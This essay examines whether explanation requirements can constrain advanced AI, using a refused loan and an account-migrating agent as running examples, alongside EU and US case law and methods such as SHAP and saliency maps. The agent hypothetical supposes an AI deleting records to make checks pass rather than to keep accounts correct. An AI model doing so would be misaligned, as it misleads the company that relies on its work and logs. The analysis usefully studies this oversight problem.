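# Whether Explainability Requirements Can Constrain Advanced AI Systems

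## Opaque models and the kinds of explanation asked of them

An explanation requirement is a legal duty to explain an AI system or a decision made with it. Such duties are older than modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, US lenders must give specific reasons when they reject an applicant. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) note in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a lender may not simply report that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The European Union has since written broader duties into its data protection law and its AI Act. Some people now propose extending such duties to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether that would constrain these models depends on what an explanation can show about them, and people use "explanation" to mean several different things.

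In the first of two hypothetical cases, a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network estimates each applicant's probability of default from about forty facts about them, and the bank refuses applicants whose probability is above a certain level. It refuses one woman and writes to tell her that her debts are too high for her income.

A company gives a week's work to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs, read files and send messages, and that chooses its own next step. The agent must move all customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one and keep working until a set of automatic checks passes. It takes several thousand steps. On Wednesday, it deletes 300 old records and writes "duplicates" in its log.

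### Why readable numbers are not reasons

A neural network is a long calculation made up of small ones. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that acts as a threshold. After training, the weights are the same for every applicant, while the activations, the numbers the neurons output, vary.

Suppose one neuron in the bank's network receives the woman's income as 0.5, her debt as 0.7 and her late payments as 0.2 (all rescaled), and its weights for them are 0.8, −1.3 and −0.6. The sum is 0.40 − 0.91 − 0.12 = −0.63. If the function turns every negative sum into zero, the neuron outputs 0, which anyone with the weights can check.

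With one neuron and three labelled inputs, a person can put the result into words as "debt outweighed income". But the neurons in the next layer receive that 0 along with the outputs of many others, each a different mixture of the same forty facts, and mix them again. A few layers on, there may be no number that stands for debt or income. Modern networks have many millions of weights, and the largest have far more. Chung and colleagues say that, exceptional cases aside, only the full model with its weights describes the complete mechanism of a deep network. Nobody can work out the reasons for a result by reading that description.

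Developers don't write reasons into the model, either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual training procedure. Developers choose the layout of the network and a loss function, a formula that measures how far its predictions fall from known answers (for the bank, which past borrowers repaid). An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the initial weights to reduce the loss. Developers accept the result if it does well on data they held back for testing. The procedure never records what a weight is for. It keeps whatever predicts well, and a sound pattern and an accidental shortcut get the same score if they fit the data equally well. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, similarly writes that developers choose the design and the learning environment, but typically not the values of the parameters.

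Stein and Raidl distinguish ignorance of what a finished network encodes from ignorance of how training produced it. Full access to the training process doesn't remove the second kind, because small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, and the outcome also depends on feedback within the process and on the particular data. They analyse networks that learn from labelled examples, like the bank's. The agent's language model has usually gone through further stages of training, which give no reason to expect that its developers can follow the process more easily.

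Secrecy is a separate problem. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that people call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if its owner published it. Disclosure would not help with the bank's network, which is opaque in the stricter sense that a person cannot trace its outputs to reasons even with full access to its numbers.

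### Five things people call an explanation

| | The refused loan | The week's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation of the system | What the model is for, what data it learned from, how often it errs | The developer's report on its tests of the agent and the failures it found |
| Reason for one output | Her debts were too high for her income | The 300 records were duplicates |
| Mechanism | The steps inside the network that turned forty facts into a score | The steps inside the language model that led from the files to the delete command |
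| Justification | Whether the bank ought to refuse someone on that ground, with those figures | Whether the agent had permission to delete the records, and whether deleting them was right |
| Objective | Little to ask: the network puts out a score, and the aims are the bank's | Whether the agent works towards correct accounts or towards checks that pass |

Documentation is the easiest of these to supply, and many laws require it. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to give clear instructions to the organisations that use them. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, but they need to describe its capacity to help explain its own output only "where applicable". The bank could have flawless instructions and still have nothing to tell the woman about her application.

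A reason for one output gives a few facts and leaves out the rest. A description of the mechanism leaves out much less. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to provide that description by finding the internal parts and steps that compute a model's outputs. But having the mechanism doesn't guarantee having a reason. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, observes that someone may learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit contributes, and still find those features inscrutable or gerrymandered. For example, the bank's engineers might discover that the refusal depended on a mix of debt, postcode and length of employment that no loan officer has a word for.

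The reason for a model's output may not justify acting on it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. "This patient has asthma" would have correctly explained a low score, but it would not have justified sending the patient home. Similarly, the bank may have refused the woman because of the debt figure in her file, even though that figure belongs to somebody else.

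An objective is what a system's behaviour is directed at across situations, as opposed to its reason for one output. Suppose the 300 old records were making one of the automatic checks fail. An agent that works towards correct accounts would delete the records if it had classed them as duplicates. An agent that works towards passing checks would delete them too. The log entry would be the same in both cases, and it could be accurate in both, because the records might really be duplicates. The two agents would behave differently only when passing a check and keeping correct accounts required different actions, which might happen on the Friday or months later in another company's system.

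Professions don't use consistent terms for these kinds of explanation. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is transparent enough if its deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards body NIST and part of a framework now under revision, associates transparency with the question "what happened", explainability with "how", and interpretability with "why". Computer scientists use the terms differently again. In *Get Your Act Together*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) call a system interpretable if a reasonably skilled user can see how the output came from the input, and explainable if it comes with an automatically generated output in the form of an explanation. A simple linear regression is therefore interpretable, but it isn't explainable until someone adds a method that puts its weights into words for a layperson.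 A vendor who calls a product explainable in this sense is describing the form of its output. Gyevnar and colleagues list accuracy as a separate requirement.

### Faithful and plausible

One way to be able to give a reason or a mechanism is to use a model that a person can follow. Rudin prints in full a model of this kind that a learning algorithm produced from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on data from Broward County were similar to those of COMPAS.

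An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls this "simulatable", meaning that someone can reasonably inspect the whole model at once and work out its output. The type of model does little to determine whether it meets this test. Lipton notes that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

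The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output afterwards. A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. For a loan decision, it might attribute most of the result to debt and a little to late payments. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. In Rudin's example, an applicant with $1000 less debt would have got the loan.

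Such an account can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language processing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone's liberty is at stake, because a judge will take it for the model's reasoning and act on it.

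An explanation can match most of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model meant to explain the first could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race.

An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions with the tool than without it, even though every highlight is false. People can't judge faithfulness by reading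 the explanation either, because that requires understanding the model well enough not to need one.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model perfectly would make the model redundant. Rudin would drop opaque models from high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. Jacovi and Goldberg accept much the same reasoning and call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", but they would measure faithfulness by degrees and ask whether it is enough for the use at hand. They also warn that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" need checking. Researchers had said this of attention, a component that weights the parts of a text, and later work cast doubt on it.

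Rudin has the stronger argument in the loan case. She reports that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features, and a credit file is that kind of data. Her remedy isn't available for the agent, because nobody has a short list of rules that can migrate a billing system. Anyone who wants the agent's week of work explained will have to settle for explanations of an opaque model and find out how faithful they are.

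### The argument for a requirement

Written out in full, the case for constraining advanced AI through explanation requirements needs five premises.

1. The law can say what an adequate explanation is.
2. Methods can supply faithful explanations of the models in question.
3. A faithful explanation of what a system did reveals what it will do elsewhere.
4. People can act on the explanation.
5. A regulator can tell a true explanation from a false one.

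The two cases depend on these to very different degrees. The woman at the bank wants to know about her own application. A faithful reason that she can check against her own papers would serve her well, and she does not need a forecast of the network's behaviour elsewhere. The company with the agent has little use for an account of Wednesday's deletion unless it helps predict what the agent will do next month, with other files and perhaps wider permissions. Newman finds this aim of prediction in the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose goals include conveying how a system will behave in the future. Predicting behaviour is a much greater demand to place on an explanation than giving the reason for a refusal.

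Researchers have already questioned the other premises. Rudin found it unclear whether the EU's data protection law requires an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model, though European courts have since begun to clarify this. On the availability of faithful explanations, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models.

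The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* includes acting on an explanation in its definition of explainability, under which people harmed by an outcome should be able to understand and challenge it. Practice has lagged behind this definition. Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most of the organisations used them to help their own engineers find faults.

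The regulator's premise matters most, because if it fails, a company can meet its duty with text that is merely plausible and nobody outside the company will notice. Lipton asked in 2016 how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing", and called the question open. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a minimum condition, which is that the check must be able to refute the explanation. The paper describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods this way by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones. A method that gives the same explanation before and after the swap has explained nothing about the model, however sensible its output looks.

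## What the law counts as an explanation

The woman whose loan the bank refused would have a right to an explanation in both the European Union and the United States. The main European rule applies when a machine makes the decision without a person, while the American rule applies whenever a lender turns an applicant down, however it made the decision.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person can get | Applies |
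| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Since May 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, and a review | From 20 November 2026 |
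| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision that relies on the output of a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Arguably since 2 August 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A refusal of credit or other adverse action | The specific principal reasons | In force |

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

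Article 15(1)(h) gives her information she can use to do this. On request, the organisation must tell her that it uses automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for her. Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble and creates no duty by itself. Legal scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

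The word "solely" also left a gap. A credit agency often calculates a score and a lender then acts on it. If someone complained, the agency could reply that it had decided nothing, and the lender could reply that one of its employees had made the decision and that it didn't know how the score worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The agency, which knows how the score works, then has to provide the information. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may still fall outside the rule, so national courts have to determine how heavily each lender relies on the score.

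### The €10 phone contract

The leading case on what the information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had predicted her behaviour.

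That judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had given CK no further information since the judgment. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's explanation.

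The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had turned her down as a credit risk. This gave the Vienna court good reason to want a way to verify such information. Without one, it argued, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless. It asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR requires.

The Court started from the wording of Article 15, which differs between language versions. The information must be useful in the Dutch text, relevant in the Romanian and important in the Polish, while the English "meaningful" can refer either to value or to intelligibility. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then looked at the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people use their Article 22 rights to comment on a decision and contest it. They can't do that properly without first understanding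 the reasons for the decision. From this and recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a concise and intelligible form.

Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. A bank that used an opaque network and published its weights and a complete log of the calculation would have disclosed the whole mechanism and still be in breach. The Court refers at one point to explaining "the functioning of the mechanism", but it evidently means something much less detailed than the steps inside a model.

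The Court also held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain. It did not forbid organisations to use models they cannot explain, but an organisation that used one would seem to have no lawful way to answer a request for an explanation.

It is less clear how much has to be explained. Paragraph 61 of the English text requires that people can understand which of their personal data the process used, and little more than a list of inputs could satisfy that. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", though it is marked as unofficial. The broader version fits the ruling better, since a list of inputs would not normally be called "procedure and principles".

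The Court also suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't use the term. The suggestion was made to one national court about one kind of profiling, so companies can't treat it as a safe harbour. But it indicates that the Court would accept an explanation that leaves out how the model combined its inputs, because a statement that a higher income would have changed the outcome doesn't include that information.

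The words "actually applied" largely settle Rudin's doubt about whether EU law requires faithful explanations. If the rating that lost CK the contract differed from the one the company had told her about, the company must explain how it reached the rating that was used. Even a convincing explanation of a calculation that wasn't used would not meet the requirement.

The Vienna judges had asked whether an explanation must contain enough for CK to test whether it is true. The Court did not hold that it must. She can, however, see the personal data the company holds on her and check that they are correct, under a different part of Article 15.

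The ruling on secrecy partly makes up for this. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. So someone outside the company can examine the formula. CK's case did not raise the question of whether an authority that had the formula of a large neural network could tell a true explanation from a false one.

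### What courts and authorities have accepted

Metikoš and Ausloos (2024), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They group the disputed points under the right's scope, its content, and its balance against other interests. Their draft predates the CK ruling, but national bodies had already moved in a similar direction on all three.

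The best-known decision on scope is probably the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling against Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and it maintained that the decisions weren't solely automated because employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than a symbolic act. It ordered Uber to tell the drivers which criteria it had used and what role those criteria had played, so that the drivers could understand and check the decisions.

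The Berlin data protection authority handled a case even closer to the refused loan. A bank's software rejected a man's online application for a credit card. He asked why, since he had a good credit score and a high regular income. The bank sent him general information about its scoring procedure but would not say what had counted against him. In 2023 the authority fined the bank €300,000. It held that the bank should have told him the data and factors behind the decision, and the criteria for refusing him in particular. The bank's documentation of its procedure may well have been accurate, but it did not give the man the reason for his refusal.

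The law used to protect secret formulas more strongly. In 2014, under Germany's earlier data protection law, the Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its formula and the weights of its factors secret. After CK, a company can still argue that a particular formula deserves protection, but it has to make the argument to an authority or court that can see the formula. In the Amsterdam and Berlin cases, the person received, or should have received, the criteria and their role in his own case, but neither body thought he needed the calculation.

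### Newer European duties

The Consumer Credit Directive will soon cover many decisions that Article 22 leaves out. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment if it involved automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her view and have the creditor review both the assessment and the decision. The processing does not have to be the sole basis for the decision, so these rights apply even if a loan officer signs off on it. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, and EU governments had to write the directive into national law before then.

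The AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, so the bank's network qualifies. Article 13 concerns the instructions that a provider gives to the organisation using the system. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, given the available tools, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and disregard or override the result. Both articles are for the bank's benefit, and a refused applicant can demand nothing under either.

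Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an organisation that used a high-risk system in a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it need not be solely automated. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so in lending, people will mostly rely on the GDPR and the credit directive. It should matter more for a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at a machine's ranking.

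It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't among those duties. It is in Chapter IX, with the rules on market surveillance and remedies, and on its face it took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, with the postponed duties. A bank could argue that no system of this kind legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't apply before then. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them is also in Chapter III, so an applicant who has the right may not know she has a reason to use it. Metikoš and Ausloos found that Article 86, like the GDPR, leaves many questions unanswered, and they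 expect the GDPR cases to help answer them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The present article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions, while the proposed version would permit such decisions under listed conditions. It would also make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The changes would settle a dispute about when companies may automate decisions, but would have little effect on what companies must explain about them. The proposal can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

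### Specific reasons in American credit law

The American duty covers only credit, but it is easier to trigger. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses an application, or takes another adverse action such as cutting an existing credit line, owes the applicant a statement of reasons, whether or not a machine was involved. The statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", as The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* quotes Regulation B, which implements the Act. The creditor can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she may ask for them.

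The official commentary on Regulation B goes into more detail about what an explanation must contain than the European texts do. The reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor it considered, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. A reason in this sense identifies an input without explaining what the model did with it or justifying its use.

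The commentary also describes ways to choose which factors to name. A creditor may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or those on which she scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that simply adds up points, and the woman gets 15 points for her debts and 20 for her payment record. People who barely passed averaged 35 for debts and 30 for payment record, while all applicants averaged 28 and 40. Compared with people who barely passed, she fell short by 20 points on debts and 10 on payment record, so her debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she fell short by 13 points on debts and 20 on payment record, so her payment record is the main reason. Both answers are accurate, and the commentary allows both methods.

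With two factors, the bank would name both, but with forty, the choice of method can determine which ones appear in the letter. The bank's network makes the problem harder because it doesn't assign separate points for debt, so another method has to estimate how much debt contributed before anyone can rank the factors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, used to have specific guidance on this. In a May 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), it said that creditors must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that creditors therefore could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. This went further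 than the Court of Justice did in CK, since it amounted to a ban on models whose refusals creditors can't explain.

A second circular, issued in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms. Creditors could not simply choose the closest reason on the list if it was inaccurate or too vague. If a model had lowered an applicant's rating because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would not be specific enough. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023), the creditor would have to give details such as the type of establishment, its location or the kind of goods.

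Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page confirms this for the 2022 circular. The agency gave general reasons. It now wants guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and it is cutting back its enforcement. It also said that many of the documents went beyond the statutes, but neither of its two examples concerned algorithms. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

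In a July 2026 trade magazine article, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reported that the agency had issued a replacement, Circular 2026-03, on 5 May. He wrote that under it, lenders that use complex algorithms remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to lenders. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page describes rules of 22 April and 1 May 2026 but doesn't mention the circular, and the list on its *Recent updates* page doesn't include it. This doesn't prove that the circular doesn't exist, because the list consists mostly of press releases and reports, and the agency began removing thousands of pages from its website that May, according to Ncontracts, a compliance software company. But Liput's description closely matches the circular of May 2022, and a new circular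 of this kind would be hard to reconcile with a policy of avoiding guidance, so he may have mistaken the old circular for a new one. Until the agency confirms the new circular, lenders should assume that there is no current federal guidance on complex algorithms.

The statute and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons. The circulars were guidance, which is generally non-binding, as the CFPB pointed out when it withdrew them. The April 2026 changes to Regulation B remove liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, and the CFPB does not list the duty to give reasons among the things it changed. Oversight, however, has weakened. The 1 May rule dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, and Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* records that the agency has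 dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. Refused applicants can still sue under the Act, but someone who gets a plausible letter has little cause to suspect that it is false.

### Colorado and other countries

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, went beyond credit to cover consequential decisions in fields such as employment, housing, insurance and lending. After an adverse decision, the company was to state the principal reasons, how and how much the AI system had contributed, and the kinds and sources of data it had used. A court order limits enforcement of the legislature's later law on the subject, SB 26-189. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) lists draft state regulations on automated decision-making among the news of September 2026, so what companies in Colorado will have to tell people is still unsettled.

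Several other countries impose duties like Europe's. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major influence on their rights and interests. Brazil's law lets them ask for the criteria and procedures behind a solely automated decision, and if the company withholds these as trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit for discrimination. Quebec's law is closer to the American one because the company must give, on request, the reasons for the decision and the principal factors and parameters that led to it. South Korea lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions. The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22 but still requires companies to give people information about significant automated decisions and a way to contest them.

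### A decision about a person

All of these duties arise when an organisation makes a decision about a person. The agent that spent a week moving customer accounts would rarely trigger one. Deleting 300 records isn't a refusal of credit, and it has no legal effect on anyone if the records really were duplicates. If one of them was a customer's only account, she might have a claim to an explanation. The company using the agent has the most reason to worry about it, but would have no such right under any of these laws.

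Where the law requires an explanation, it rarely requires an account of how the system works internally. American lenders must name a few factors, Article 86 covers the main elements of a decision, and the Court of Justice held that a full account of the steps would not satisfy the duty. This makes sense for people who want to contest a refusal, and it lets a bank comply without anyone understanding how its network combines forty facts about an applicant. But the bank does need to know which of those facts made the difference in the applicant's case, and it can't learn that by inspecting the network's weights.

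## Whether feature attributions describe the model

The bank can find out which facts counted against the woman by running its network again with altered inputs, or by calculating how sensitive her score is to each input. A feature attribution condenses the results into one number per input, and the largest numbers can become the reasons in the letter. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rejected applicant whose short time in employment counted most against him, while his €75,000 income counted most in his favour. Software can produce such a list for almost any model. But the numbers depend on choices that the letter wouldn't mention, so two banks with the same network could honestly give the same applicant different reasons.

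### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs each one through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients are the attributions. They describe an approximation of the model for files similar to the applicant's, and they can change when LIME generates a new random set of copies. In tests on artificial data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP, its main rival.

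SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. In a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a baseline, which is a comparison case or group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. SHAP therefore switches the inputs from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, and averages the effect of switching input i over every possible order.

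With forty inputs, the formula covers about 550 billion sets for each input, so evaluating it directly is impractical. One version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values by sampling, and another, TreeSHAP, uses a shortcut that works only for models made of decision trees.

Saliency maps are attributions for images, with each pixel as an input. The simplest map colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient × Input multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image.

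### One applicant and three baselines

Suppose a model adds 10 risk points only if an applicant has both a short credit history and a high card balance, and a particular applicant has both. The two inputs can be switched in only two orders.

If the baseline has neither factor, switching the history first leaves the score at 0, and switching the balance then raises it to 10. In the other order, switching the history adds the 10 points. SHAP averages the two orders, so each factor gets 5 points. If the baseline instead has a short history and a low balance, switching the history changes nothing in either order because the baseline already has the applicant's value, so the balance gets all 10 points.

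| Baseline | Short history | High balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long history, low balance | 5 | 5 |
| Short history, low balance | 0 | 10 |
| Long history, high balance | 10 | 0 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. In practice, SHAP usually averages over a group of people. If half the group resembles the first row, 30% the second and 20% the third, history gets 4.5 points and balance 5.5. Swapping the 30% and the 20% makes history the main reason. The American rules on refusal letters allow a similar choice between comparison groups, as the scorecard example showed, but there the lender at least knows how many points each factor is worth.

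None of the rows shows what would happen if the applicant changed one factor. A longer history would remove all 10 points, even though the second row assigns none to history. LIME does somewhat better. Suppose it tries all four possible files, with a weight of 1 for the applicant's own file, 1/4 for each file with one difference and 1/16 for the file with two. The best-fitting formula gives each factor 8 points. With equal weights it would give each 5, and as the weights concentrate on the applicant's own file, the points for each factor approach 10, which is the true effect of changing either one alone.

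It would be more accurate to credit the pair of factors with 10 points, since that figure is the same under all three baselines. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes grouped attributions like this one instead. Finding the right groups is difficult when a model has forty inputs.

### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

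The random-weights test mentioned earlier comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They randomised the weights of trained image networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and after each step redrew the saliency maps and measured how closely the pixel rankings matched the original ones. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Those networks did no better than chance on new images.

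The maps from plain gradients changed in both experiments, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, gave practically the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", were scrambled almost immediately. An edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produced images that looked much like some of the maps.

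*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the object that mattered and gave a visibly different map for a random network. Its earlier failure may therefore have come partly from the choice of images. The paper also concludes that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map can still misdescribe what the network does with them. Developers continue to use the test as a minimum check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps of its own image model changed considerably when the weights were random.

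Comparing saliency maps with expert judgement doesn't show whether the maps are faithful to the model, either. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 chest X-ray benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, in which all seven saliency methods performed significantly worse than radiologists. The maps may have misrepresented what the network relied on, or they may have correctly shown that it relied on the wrong part of the X-ray.

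### Different methods, different reasons

A bank is more likely to run into the problem when two tools give different reasons for the same refusal. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a past bankruptcy made denial more likely and another in which it made denial less likely. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That was a judgement about which explanation was plausible, and the model may really have treated bankruptcy as a good sign, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

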